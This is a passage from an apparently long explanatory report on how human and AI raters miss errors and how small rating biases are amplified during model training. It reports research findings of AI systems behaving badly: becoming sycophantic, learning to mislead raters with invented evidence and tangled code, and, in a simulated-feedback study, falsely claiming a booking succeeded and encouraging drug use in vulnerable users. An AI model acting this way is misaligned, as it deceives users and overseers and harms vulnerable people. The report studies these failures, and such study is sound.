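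The pilot study would apply these measures to three stages in the training of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. The study can test whether the measures work, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say it can't show that strain caused anything. GPT-4o, not a person, judged the newly generated answers for that model's preference training. To test whether strain is a cause, researchers would need company records of what each rater had seen and chosen over time, or an experiment that puts some raters under stress, which raises ethical problems.

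### What conditions leave unexplained

Only Beck's experiment varied working conditions and counted missed errors against an answer key, but its participants were checking figures in tables. Beck and colleagues cite another experiment in which people relied more on an AI's suggestion when they had less time to decide. Five-minute targets therefore probably cause preference raters to miss faults too, but any estimate of the size of the effect would be a guess.

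People also miss faults when nobody is rushing them. The developers who compared programs for security usually saw no difference even after about nine minutes on a pair. The programmers who judged coding answers accepted many wrong ones even though they could search the web and run the code. More time would presumably have helped some of them, but a programmer who has never heard of a vulnerability may not know what to search for.

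Hosking's study comes closest to a direct comparison, but it can't separate these causes either. The three researchers found far more factual errors than their hurried crowdworkers did. Besides having more time, they had a personal stake in the result and had designed the error categories themselves.

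## Would more expert or better-equipped raters catch more?

More knowledgeable or careful raters usually catch more errors than crowdworkers do, but they still disagree with each other and miss small errors. Critiques written by a model have helped raters find flaws they would have missed, but raters who see an AI's answer tend to repeat its mistakes.

### Three limits on what a rater can catch

A rater who doesn't know how altitude affects boiling has no grounds to reject Answer A. Another rater may know enough to check a report with 200 citations but lack the time, since checking them at five minutes each would take nearly 17 hours. Some work requires more expertise than any one person has. A drug trial plan might depend on pharmacology, statistics and several thousand lines of code, and perhaps nobody knows all three well enough to vouch for the whole plan.

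To find out which limit applies, researchers could give the same answers to specialists and generalists, and give a random subset of each group more time. They could then mark the passage containing each error and ask everyone to look again.

| What limits the rater | Effect of more time | Effect of specialist knowledge | Effect of marking the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Small, unless the rater can look things up | Large | Small |
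| Time | Large | Moderate, if specialists work faster | Large |
| No single person can check the work | Small | Small | Large only if one person can check that passage alone |

Most studies have compared groups of raters that differ in several ways at once. Even raters with enough knowledge and time may read carelessly.

### How experts and crowdworkers compare

Careful reading alone can make a large difference. *LongEval* (2023) describes a screening test in which people looked for errors planted in summaries. Crowdworkers with good records on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were right 62% of the time, and freelancers with professional writing experience 90%. If people guessed when unsure, the crowdworkers knew the answer 24% of the time and the freelancers 80%. Anyone with the original text can check a summary against it, so the freelancers' advantage probably came from skill and care in reading.

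Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had 377 crowdworkers and 20 people with master's degrees judge the same AI answers. GPT-4 wrote correct and flawed answers, about 50 or 100 words long, to 40 general questions, such as how to deal with stress. Minor errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers, while major ones included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day. Wu and Aji turned the raters' choices into Elo ratings, which the table converts into how often the correct answer would win.

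| Comparison | Crowdworkers | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Long correct answer against long answer with major errors | 59% | 83% |
| Short correct answer against long answer with major errors | 42% | 69% |
| Short correct answer against long answer with one minor error | 35% | 35% |

The graduates were much better than the crowdworkers at rejecting answers with major errors, but when the error was minor, they favoured the longer answer just as strongly. Their percentages are rough, because each version of an answer appeared in only about 33 comparisons. Wu and Aji call the graduates experts, but the questions needed no specialist knowledge, so the result is better evidence about careful reading than about expertise.

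Crowdworkers were not significantly better at catching errors when they judged accuracy separately from helpfulness and language. This suggests that they had missed the errors, since people who had noticed and forgiven them could have given the responses lower accuracy ratings.

Experts and crowdworkers give different reasons for their choices. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare long answers to questions from Reddit. They read 50 of the experts' explanations and 50 from crowdworkers who had rated answers for WebGPT. The experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 explanations and the crowdworkers in 20. Completeness was decisive in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers more often cited conciseness and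 specific detail, which are easier to judge without knowing the subject.

The two groups had rated different questions, though, and the experts' explanations were about three times as long, which left more room to mention accuracy. Wu's experiment with swapped answers is another reason not to take such explanations at face value. But some experts did identify real errors, such as an answer's claim that blood thinners break up clots.

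In medicine, laypeople may miss differences that doctors notice. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the same 90 answers that three AI models gave to questions patients had posted online. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between models, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. But the physicians rated qualities such as accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated clarity, usefulness and trustworthiness. Both groups could be right, since an answer can be clear but medically incomplete.

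Other evidence on laypeople is mixed. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), laypeople rated inaccurate AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as doctors' answers. Participants in *But it sounded confident* often recognised inaccurate medical advice but could miss errors, especially when a condition was ambiguous or seemed low-risk.

### Where experts disagree

In the fields where more than one expert rated the answers, agreement among Xu's experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question, so haste is unlikely to be the main reason they disagreed. Xu and colleagues think the experts valued different things. One might prefer a complete answer, and another an answer a beginner could follow.

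Agreement was also low in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), where five specialists, four with doctorates, ranked long AI-written research reports three at a time. They agreed 55% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of reports, it is barely better than chance, because two people who order a pair at random agree half the time. With agreement this low, one specialist's ranking would be a poor gold label for such reports. The specialists may have disagreed because they read different parts closely or cared about different qualities, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

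### When claimed expertise is empty

Companies that pay for expert raters may not get expertise. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people to decide whether "they" in Reddit comments meant a group, an unspecified person or one particular person. Crowdworkers who had listed "English language" as a skill were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for other crowdworkers. Locally recruited linguistics students were right 80.8% of the time, although English was their second language.

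Only seven students took part, and their lead over the crowdworkers could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The platform's label is also vague and may have attracted people who write well but have never studied linguistics. The label evidently did little to help find people who would be good at this task.

The crowd did include capable raters. When Hartmann dropped participants who failed attention checks and kept the more accurate half of the rest, 18 of the remaining 20 were crowdworkers, and the group's average accuracy was 78.5%. Choosing people by their scores is bound to raise the average, but the result shows that a work sample could have identified capable raters whom the label did not. The students had also shown their ability beforehand, since Hartmann recruited them for doing well in linguistics classes.

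### Critiques from a model

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model could point raters to flaws. They asked people to criticise summaries, including some that other people had written to mislead. Raters working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, while those who also saw up to eight criticisms from a model found it 45% of the time.

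The share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed, at 73% without help and 71% with it. But raters with help made more criticisms overall. Valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

These raters missed nearly three quarters of the planted flaws when they worked alone. A lack of time or specialist knowledge cannot easily explain this, because they had no time limit and the original text contained what they needed. However, the instructions told them to read only as much of the text as they needed, which may have led some to skim.

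McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested this on code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, and other contractors reviewed the programs. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to write critiques, still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than they did. It also reported more nonexistent bugs and more trivial problems. On a separate set of real bugs, reviewers who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote critiques about as complete as the model's own, with fewer nonexistent bugs.

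McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the reviewers' disadvantage to three causes, from most to least important: they wrote shorter reviews, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular software library, and some bugs were hard to spot. If that order is right, effort mattered more than knowledge, even for experienced people with plenty of time. But the ranking is the researchers' impression from reading the reviews, and they did not test it by varying each cause.

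CriticGPT also checked answers in ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the critique substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Convincing but mistaken critiques could also have lowered some ratings.

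A better test would compare a model trained on ratings made with critiques with one trained on ratings made without them. McAleese and colleagues considered this too expensive and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to a better model. They note that this assumption could fail if critiques add a consistent bias of their own.

### Help that leads raters astray

Help can mislead raters, depending partly on what it shows them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, had people fact-check single sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and an AI fact-checker was right 87.7%. For the roughly one in seven sentences where the AI had low confidence, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for these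 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tried nine kinds of AI help on the sentences the AI was unsure about. When raters saw only search results and quoted evidence, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, and did not fall on those it had judged wrongly. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong.

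When the human raters were given only the evidence, the combined system was 91.3% accurate. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

In a later round, evidence no longer improved raters' accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it. These raters came from the same pool but had more practice, and individuals without help were right 82.7% of the time. Practice may have made them better at checking facts without making them specialists, though weaker raters may also have dropped out.

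A broader study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), found that help made raters worse at correcting the AI's mistakes. It collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, signs of deception and unsafe plans by AI agents, and used the most common answer among three raters. One form of help listed up to three possible answers with short reasons. The other split the task into smaller questions. On the dataset where the researchers checked, the AI had already answered 96% of those questions.

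| Form of help | Accuracy where the AI was wrong, without help | Accuracy where the AI was wrong, with help | Change where the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 36.7% | 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Smaller questions | 36.2% | 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with possible answers and 64.5% with smaller questions. A developer who looked only at the average would have missed that people were correcting far fewer of the AI's errors.

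The effect varied widely by task. Both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but the list of possible answers lowered it by 26.3 points on one set of factual questions. The assistant could not search the web, which may have contributed to that drop. Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational, so the help may not have caused all of these differences.

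Sometimes the AI ranked a wrong answer highest but also listed the right one. On two of the tasks, raters choosing from such lists picked the right answer only 11% and 16% of the time, while picking at random would have found it at least a third of the time. The raters couldn't see the AI's ranking, so the wrong answer, or the reason given for it, apparently looked better to them too.

Experts may be better at resisting bad advice. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) had 12 people with teaching experience score teaching videos, first alone and then with an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts tended to agree less with the wrong scores. In a pair of one wrong and one sound score, their agreement ratings would have identified the wrong one about 77% of the time.

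The AI's help also reduced the experts' average error on a five-point scale from 0.87 to 0.73, but these averages exclude every score the researchers had altered. The researcher who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments, so the reference scores may have favoured experts who followed them. The altered scores were off by at least two points, and more of the experts might have missed subtler mistakes.

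### When the model knows more than the rater

Hiring specialists helps less once a model knows more than they do. In 2025, this seemed some way off for specialist labelling. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that standard models then matched expert labels in finance, law and biomedicine only 63% to 69% of the time on average. In Hartmann's language test in November 2026, the best model, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the majority vote of the students and self-declared experts. Only one of the 73 people, a student, beat the model.

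These tasks are too different to measure progress between the two years. But in Hartmann's test, using the human majority as the gold label would have marked at least 8% of the model's answers wrong even though they were right (94.5 − 86.2 = 8.3).

People's mistakes in that test were still useful. The instructions classed "everyone" as plural, but many participants treated it as generic, apparently because a statement about everyone applies to each person. Hartmann revised the categories as a result. The models more often followed the instructions as written, so their answers gave less sign of a problem with the instructions.

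Jain and colleagues argue that people should stay involved even if AI raters become better overall. They give three reasons: AI ability is uneven, so people may still do better on some cases; people are by definition the authority on their own preferences; and a capable AI might deliberately sabotage the ratings. The point about preferences applies to questions like whether a user wanted a shorter answer, but it doesn't help a rater decide whether a program is secure.

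The argument from uneven ability works only if someone can tell when to trust the person over the AI. In the October 2026 study, always picking the correct side when the raters and the AI disagreed would have given 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for the AI alone. Shi and colleagues tried to make that choice across 260 combinations of tasks, models and confidence measures. Even with the best selection rule for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below the better of the raters alone and the AI alone. They chose tasks on which models did poorly, so people probably have less to correct in ordinary work.

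For work that no single person can check, Shi and colleagues suggest having AI produce evidence, tests or smaller questions that people can assess. A rater who can't follow a long program can still see whether it passes a test, though a test reveals only the faults it covers. Splitting the work among specialists can also miss faults, because some appear only when the parts are combined. For example, one specialist might approve a program that records a dose in milligrams, while another approves one that reads the same number as micrograms.

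## How does a small bias in ratings become a large change in a model?

A small bias in the ratings can become a strong tendency in the model, because training favours whichever answers score higher, even when the difference is small. In an idealized calculation where raters choose the answer that agrees with a mistaken user 55% of the time, optimization can raise the model's rate of agreement from 30% to 76%. Experiments support the direction of the effect, but the best-known evidence that models learn to mislead raters comes from an experiment with serious faults. The clearest case in a real product involved users' clicks rather than paid ratings.

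### The arithmetic of amplification

In the idealized solution that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the trained model's probability of giving an answer y is

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z

Here π₀(y) is the answer's probability under the base policy, r(y) is its reward, Z rescales the probabilities, and β is the optimization pressure. At β = 0 the policy is unchanged, and as β grows, probability shifts from the other answers to the high-reward ones.

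Suppose a user falsely claims that water boils at a higher temperature on a mountain. The base policy agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. When raters compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one that is otherwise the same, they choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. The reward gap for a trait is the average reward of answers that have it minus the average reward of answers that lack it. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap for agreement is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.20β).

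| β | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30% |
| 1 | 1.22 | 34% |
| 5 | 2.73 | 54% |
| 10 | 7.44 | 76% |

The raters in this example are close to indifferent, choosing the correction 45% of the time. The trained model still agrees most of the time because the reward it gains by agreeing more often exceeds the penalty. Raising the agreement rate from 30% to 76% increases the average reward by about 0.093. The penalty for moving that far from the base policy is the KL divergence divided by β, which is only about 0.045 at β = 10.

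A 55% preference is realistic because it matches the Chatbot Arena figure in the Meta study of sycophancy described earlier (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) for pairs where only one answer wrongly agreed with the user. It is harder to say which row of the table is realistic, because β has no natural scale. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β.

Best-of-N amplifies a preference differently because it uses only the ranking of the answers. If an answer scores higher than a fraction U of the base policy's answers, best-of-N makes it N × U^(N−1) times as likely. With N = 16, an answer at the 90th percentile becomes about 3.3 times as likely, while a median answer becomes about 1/2,000 as likely.

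The size of the gap matters in best-of-N because rewards also vary with clarity, length and much else. If the reward depended on agreement alone, even a tiny gap would make best-of-N pick an agreeing answer whenever the candidates included one, which happens 76% of the time with four candidates (1 − 0.7⁴). The other variation dilutes this effect. If it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-16 raises agreement only to about 38%. In the formula for training, the other variation cancels out as long as it is the same for agreeing and correcting answers.

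### Why an overlooked fault can still spread

If raters merely overlook a fault, training neither removes it nor makes it more common. For example, if they choose at random between agreement and correction, the reward gap is zero and the model keeps agreeing 30% of the time at any value of β.

A fault becomes more common when it comes with something raters like. Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a trait more common exactly when, across the base policy's answers to a prompt, the trait is positively correlated with e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training favors high-reward answers. The trait doesn't have to cause the high reward. If answers with errors also tend to be more detailed, and raters like detail, errors can become more common even though no rater wanted them.

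This also helps explain how answer length could double when the WebGPT raters only slightly preferred longer answers. The reward model also gave length more weight than the raters did, and training amplifies that kind of distortion too.

### When the effect vanishes or reverses

The effect depends on how often the base policy already shows the trait. If it never agrees with a false claim, reweighting cannot make it start. Shapira and colleagues say that a base policy confident in its own knowledge "effectively eliminates" the amplification, which is roughly right in absolute terms. With the same reward gap and β = 10, a model that initially agrees 1% of the time ends at 7%, a rise of 6 percentage points instead of 46. But that is still seven times as many sycophantic answers, which could matter in a product with millions of users.

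A few very good corrections can reverse the effect. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0 and the tenth, which is unusually clear and tactful, has a reward of 5. Corrections then average 0.5, so the reward gap favours agreement. At β = 0.1, agreement rises from 30% to 31%. At β = 1, it falls to 7%, because the exponential gives the rare excellent correction far more weight. A few highly rated flattering answers can likewise outweigh many decent corrections. The gap in average reward is therefore a reliable guide only when optimization pressure is weak.

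It is also possible for raters to prefer agreement in most comparisons without creating a positive reward gap. What counts is the average log-odds over mixed pairs, meaning pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so grovelling that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs overall. But the average log-odds are

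0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −0.09

so the reward model learns to penalize agreement slightly. A simple win rate, like most of those in studies of raters, can't rule this out.

All of this assumes that the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices. It can't fit circular preferences, such as when raters prefer B to D, D to C, and C to B. Shapira and colleagues construct such a case, in which the average log-odds favour agreement (0.32) but the best-fitting rewards favour correction (a gap of −0.07).

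They also prove that when the fit is imperfect, the reward gap is at least the average log-odds minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting how often raters choose the agreeing answer, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. When the bias is small, the reward model must be accurate for this bound to be positive. If the probabilities range from 10% to 90%, an average error of two percentage points makes the subtracted term 0.02/0.09, or 0.22, which is larger than the log-odds of 0.20 in the worked example. The theorem then no longer guarantees a positive gap, though the gap might well still be positive.

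The formula also describes an ideal result. In practice, a reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, and a language model only approximates the best solution. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that either limitation could change the outcome.

### A test on public reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using questions with known answers. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure"). In others, the user challenged the assistant's first reply by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to put accuracy first. Three public reward models, all trained on human preferences, then scored the answers.

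Between 30% and 40% of prompts had a positive reward gap. The share was similar across the three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Challenges produced slightly more positive gaps than suggestions did.

For most prompts, these reward models preferred the correction. The formula implies that weak optimization makes a model less sycophantic on those prompts and more sycophantic on the others. Shapira and colleagues tested this with best-of-N sampling, using answers from a different language model that had no instructions to agree or correct. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative one.

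That result is less surprising than it sounds, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winning answers. Still, it shows that a gap measured on one model's scripted answers can predict how selection will affect another model's ordinary answers. A publicly available version of that second model, trained with reinforcement learning, was also more sycophantic than the version it started from. But its training didn't use the reward models the researchers had measured, so the comparison doesn't test the predicted link.

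The 30% to 40% figure may partly reflect style. A model told to support the user probably writes more warmly and with fewer hedges, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also contain no mistake to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue. The largest reward model had only 7 billion parameters, so companies' own reward models may behave differently.

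None of this measures raters directly. The theorems link raters' choices to the reward and the reward to the trained model, but the experiment tests only the link between the reward and the trained model. During Claude 2's training, some kinds of sycophancy grew and others didn't, which is compatible with a reward gap that varies from prompt to prompt.

### Do models learn to mislead raters?

Training could also change a model's wrong answers so that raters catch fewer of them. Suppose half of the wrong answers are clumsy and half are polished, and raters approve 20% of the clumsy ones and 70% of the polished ones. The false approval rate is then 45%. If training raises the polished share of wrong answers to 90%, the false approval rate rises to 65%, even though the raters are as careful as before.

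*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reported a change of about this size. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming. Raters in a pilot study had typically written two or three simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

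They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge answers from before and after training. Readers had three minutes per question and could see the text, while students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, and students earned between $1 and $9 depending on whether they were right and how confident they were, so both groups had a reason to be accurate.

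To make the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The error rate in the table covers both right and wrong answers.

| Task and source of reward | False approval rate before | False approval rate after | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
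| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models became barely more accurate, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the first reward model, readers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on two-option questions, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

Error rates rose for at least 71% of raters in each setting, so the change doesn't seem to come from a few gullible raters. It doesn't seem to come from declining effort either, since readers used the full three minutes both times and students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. But three minutes is very little time for these texts, which average about 5,000 tokens and would take most people around 15 minutes to read.

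Raters' comments suggest that the reading model made up more convincing evidence after training, including statistics, and that its arguments had fewer contradictions. Before training, its made-up evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. The comments also suggest that programs written after training had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so students relied on tests instead of reading the code. Some wrong programs passed all three to five tests that a student wrote.

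### The failed replication

Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of standard training that was not designed to produce deception. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading model had little chance of learning to answer correctly.

The code cut each story off after a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. Some cutting was necessary because Llama 2, the model in the experiment, could take in only 4,096 tokens, but the code kept only about an eighth of that limit. The reward models were not given the story. They scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so they could not check a quotation or a claim about the plot.

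Under these conditions, the reward model scores correct and wrong answers equally well, and the language model usually can't distinguish them either, so training can only make the arguments more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. It no longer chose between the options and instead argued for its usual letter.

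They then gave the full story to both the language model and the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original set-up, it had stayed near 50%, which is what guessing would achieve.

Chandna and colleagues had changed three things at once, so they ran a further test that kept the newer model and the reasoning but left the text out again. Accuracy again stayed close to chance, which is good evidence that the missing text had prevented learning. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the test did not reproduce what they call reward hacking. Their summary attributes the reward hacking in the original entirely to the missing text. The further test doesn't support that, because the reward hacking disappeared even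 though the text was still missing. The newer model or the added reasoning must have contributed to the change.

The original authors replied that the information was missing by design. They argued that people with limited time can't check a long article either, and that human judges in earlier research hadn't seen the whole story. They added that common training software cuts long texts short, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this.

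This is a better defence of the reward model than of the language model. Raters may realistically have no time to read the source, though even the readers in Wen's study could look at the passage for three minutes. A developer who asks a model thousands of questions about text it hasn't been given has made a mistake, and would probably notice when the model answered A every time. The 2024 paper doesn't mention either limitation, so its readers couldn't take them into account.

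In their critique, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study, so we don't know how often people would approve the corrected model's remaining wrong answers. If the false approval rate still rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, people would wrongly approve about 20% of all answers after training (0.28 × 0.702), compared with 24% before (0.51 × 0.467). Wrong answers would be harder to catch, but they would fall from 51% to 28% of all answers.

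For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code had truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could encourage dense, unreadable code. They didn't retrain that model, so its results are in doubt but not refuted. The reward was also a pair of easy tests rather than a model of human preferences, which makes the setup closer to a badly specified checker than to ordinary RLHF.

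Wen's human measurements still show that people approved more of the trained models' wrong answers, so a model can become more misleading without anyone intending it. The experiment doesn't show that this happens when the model has the information it needs to answer correctly and the reward model has the information it needs to judge the answer.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar combination. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, a 48% increase. On a test called Marketplace, four kinds of misleading language also became more common: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression). These results are consistent with misleading language earning higher ratings, but they don't prove that it does.

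### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented case of such a change in a widely used product. OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT on Friday, 25 April. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong and had changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

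The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

A modest change in how two rewards are weighted can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main reward scores a sycophantic answer 0.2 below a correction, while a reward based on users' clicks scores it 0.6 above. With weights of 90% and 10%, the combined gap is −0.12, and at β = 10 a model that agreed 30% of the time drops to 11%. With the same scores but weights of 70% and 30%, the gap is +0.04 and agreement rises from 30% to 39%.

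OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI thinks each change may have played a part. The company also doesn't say what its primary reward signal consisted of. It may have included paid ratings, but the episode doesn't show whether paid raters cause sycophancy or resist it.

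OpenAI's tests before release were unlikely to reveal the model's sycophancy, partly because they relied on user approval, which had helped to cause it. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and most of its automated tests looked good. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions.

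### Training on users' reactions

Users give a heart to about one in a thousand messages from the Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a message would receive one. They combined it with one reward model trained on paid raters' preferences for helpfulness and another for safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts had.

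| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Messages containing "bye" | Average helpfulness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

The heart counts and their baseline come from a live test in which each version answered at least a million prompts. The 28% increase is real but small in absolute terms, about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

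The rise in "bye" is an example of amplification. People often leave a heart when they end a conversation on a good note, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive one. The model with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye four times as often as the baseline, sometimes repeatedly, to users who had typed gibberish or just "ok". Most of the hearts in the training data came from users' gratitude rather than from the farewell itself, but the formula requires only that farewells and hearts occur together.

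Response length stayed almost constant because Han and colleagues had made sure beforehand that the predicted hearts depended little on it. Instead, the model became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, even though users seemed to give hearts to factual answers they believed were correct. The paid raters' reward limited the damage, but the average helpfulness reward still fell by 16% when hearts were given the highest weight.

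In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explored how much worse this could get by training Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and got an error that the user couldn't see. Because users disliked hearing about errors, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, it learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement.

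Only some people would reward such advice, so the researchers also tried making only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable. The assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving everyone else sensible advice. Under Shapira's formula, a small minority can be enough because training reweights the answers to each prompt separately. The change in answers to vulnerable users therefore depends on the reward gap on their own prompts, and the other 98% have no influence on those answers as long as the model can tell the two groups apart.

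Vulnerable users were easy to identify in this simulation because each one's background contained signs that the person was gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Real users reveal such things less plainly, and their clicks are rarer and noisier. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback was also unrealistic. Their results show what a model can learn when harmful answers reliably earn approval, but they don't measure how often real users approve of such answers.

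These experiments provide little evidence about ratings from paid strangers, who follow instructions and usually have no stake in the conversation. Chandna and colleagues make the same distinction. They accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, but doubt that Wen's experiment shows how much ordinary training on paid ratings produces it.

Paid ratings also have problems under strong optimization. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team considered user signals such as emoji reactions too noisy to be the main reward, so it relied on trained raters who chose the more engaging of two replies. It also predicted whether a user would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up, but used these predictions only to help select training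 examples.

Of the eight versions released to the public, all but version 12 increased how much people used the characters. A reward model trained on rated replies from real conversations scored that version higher more than 70% of the time, yet people used it less than the version it was meant to replace. Its replies contained far more emoji, even though the team had filtered its preference pairs to limit differences in emoji and length. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting to the reward. They changed the raters' guidelines and the mix of training data, and the next three versions used fewer emoji.

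## Do bias corrections and AI judges solve the problem?

Bias corrections and AI judges solve only part of the problem. Developers can reduce a bias they already know about, such as a preference for long answers, but correcting one trait sometimes makes another worse. Agreement with mistaken users is harder to correct, because reward models don't cleanly separate it from agreement with users who are right. AI judges share several human biases, and a badly worded rubric can make a model more sycophantic. Automatic checks avoid human bias but work only for answers that a program can verify.

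### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

A developer who knows that a reward model favours a trait can subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that has it. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that keeps training from making a model agree more often with a user's false belief:

λ = max(0, ln(m₁/m₀)/β)

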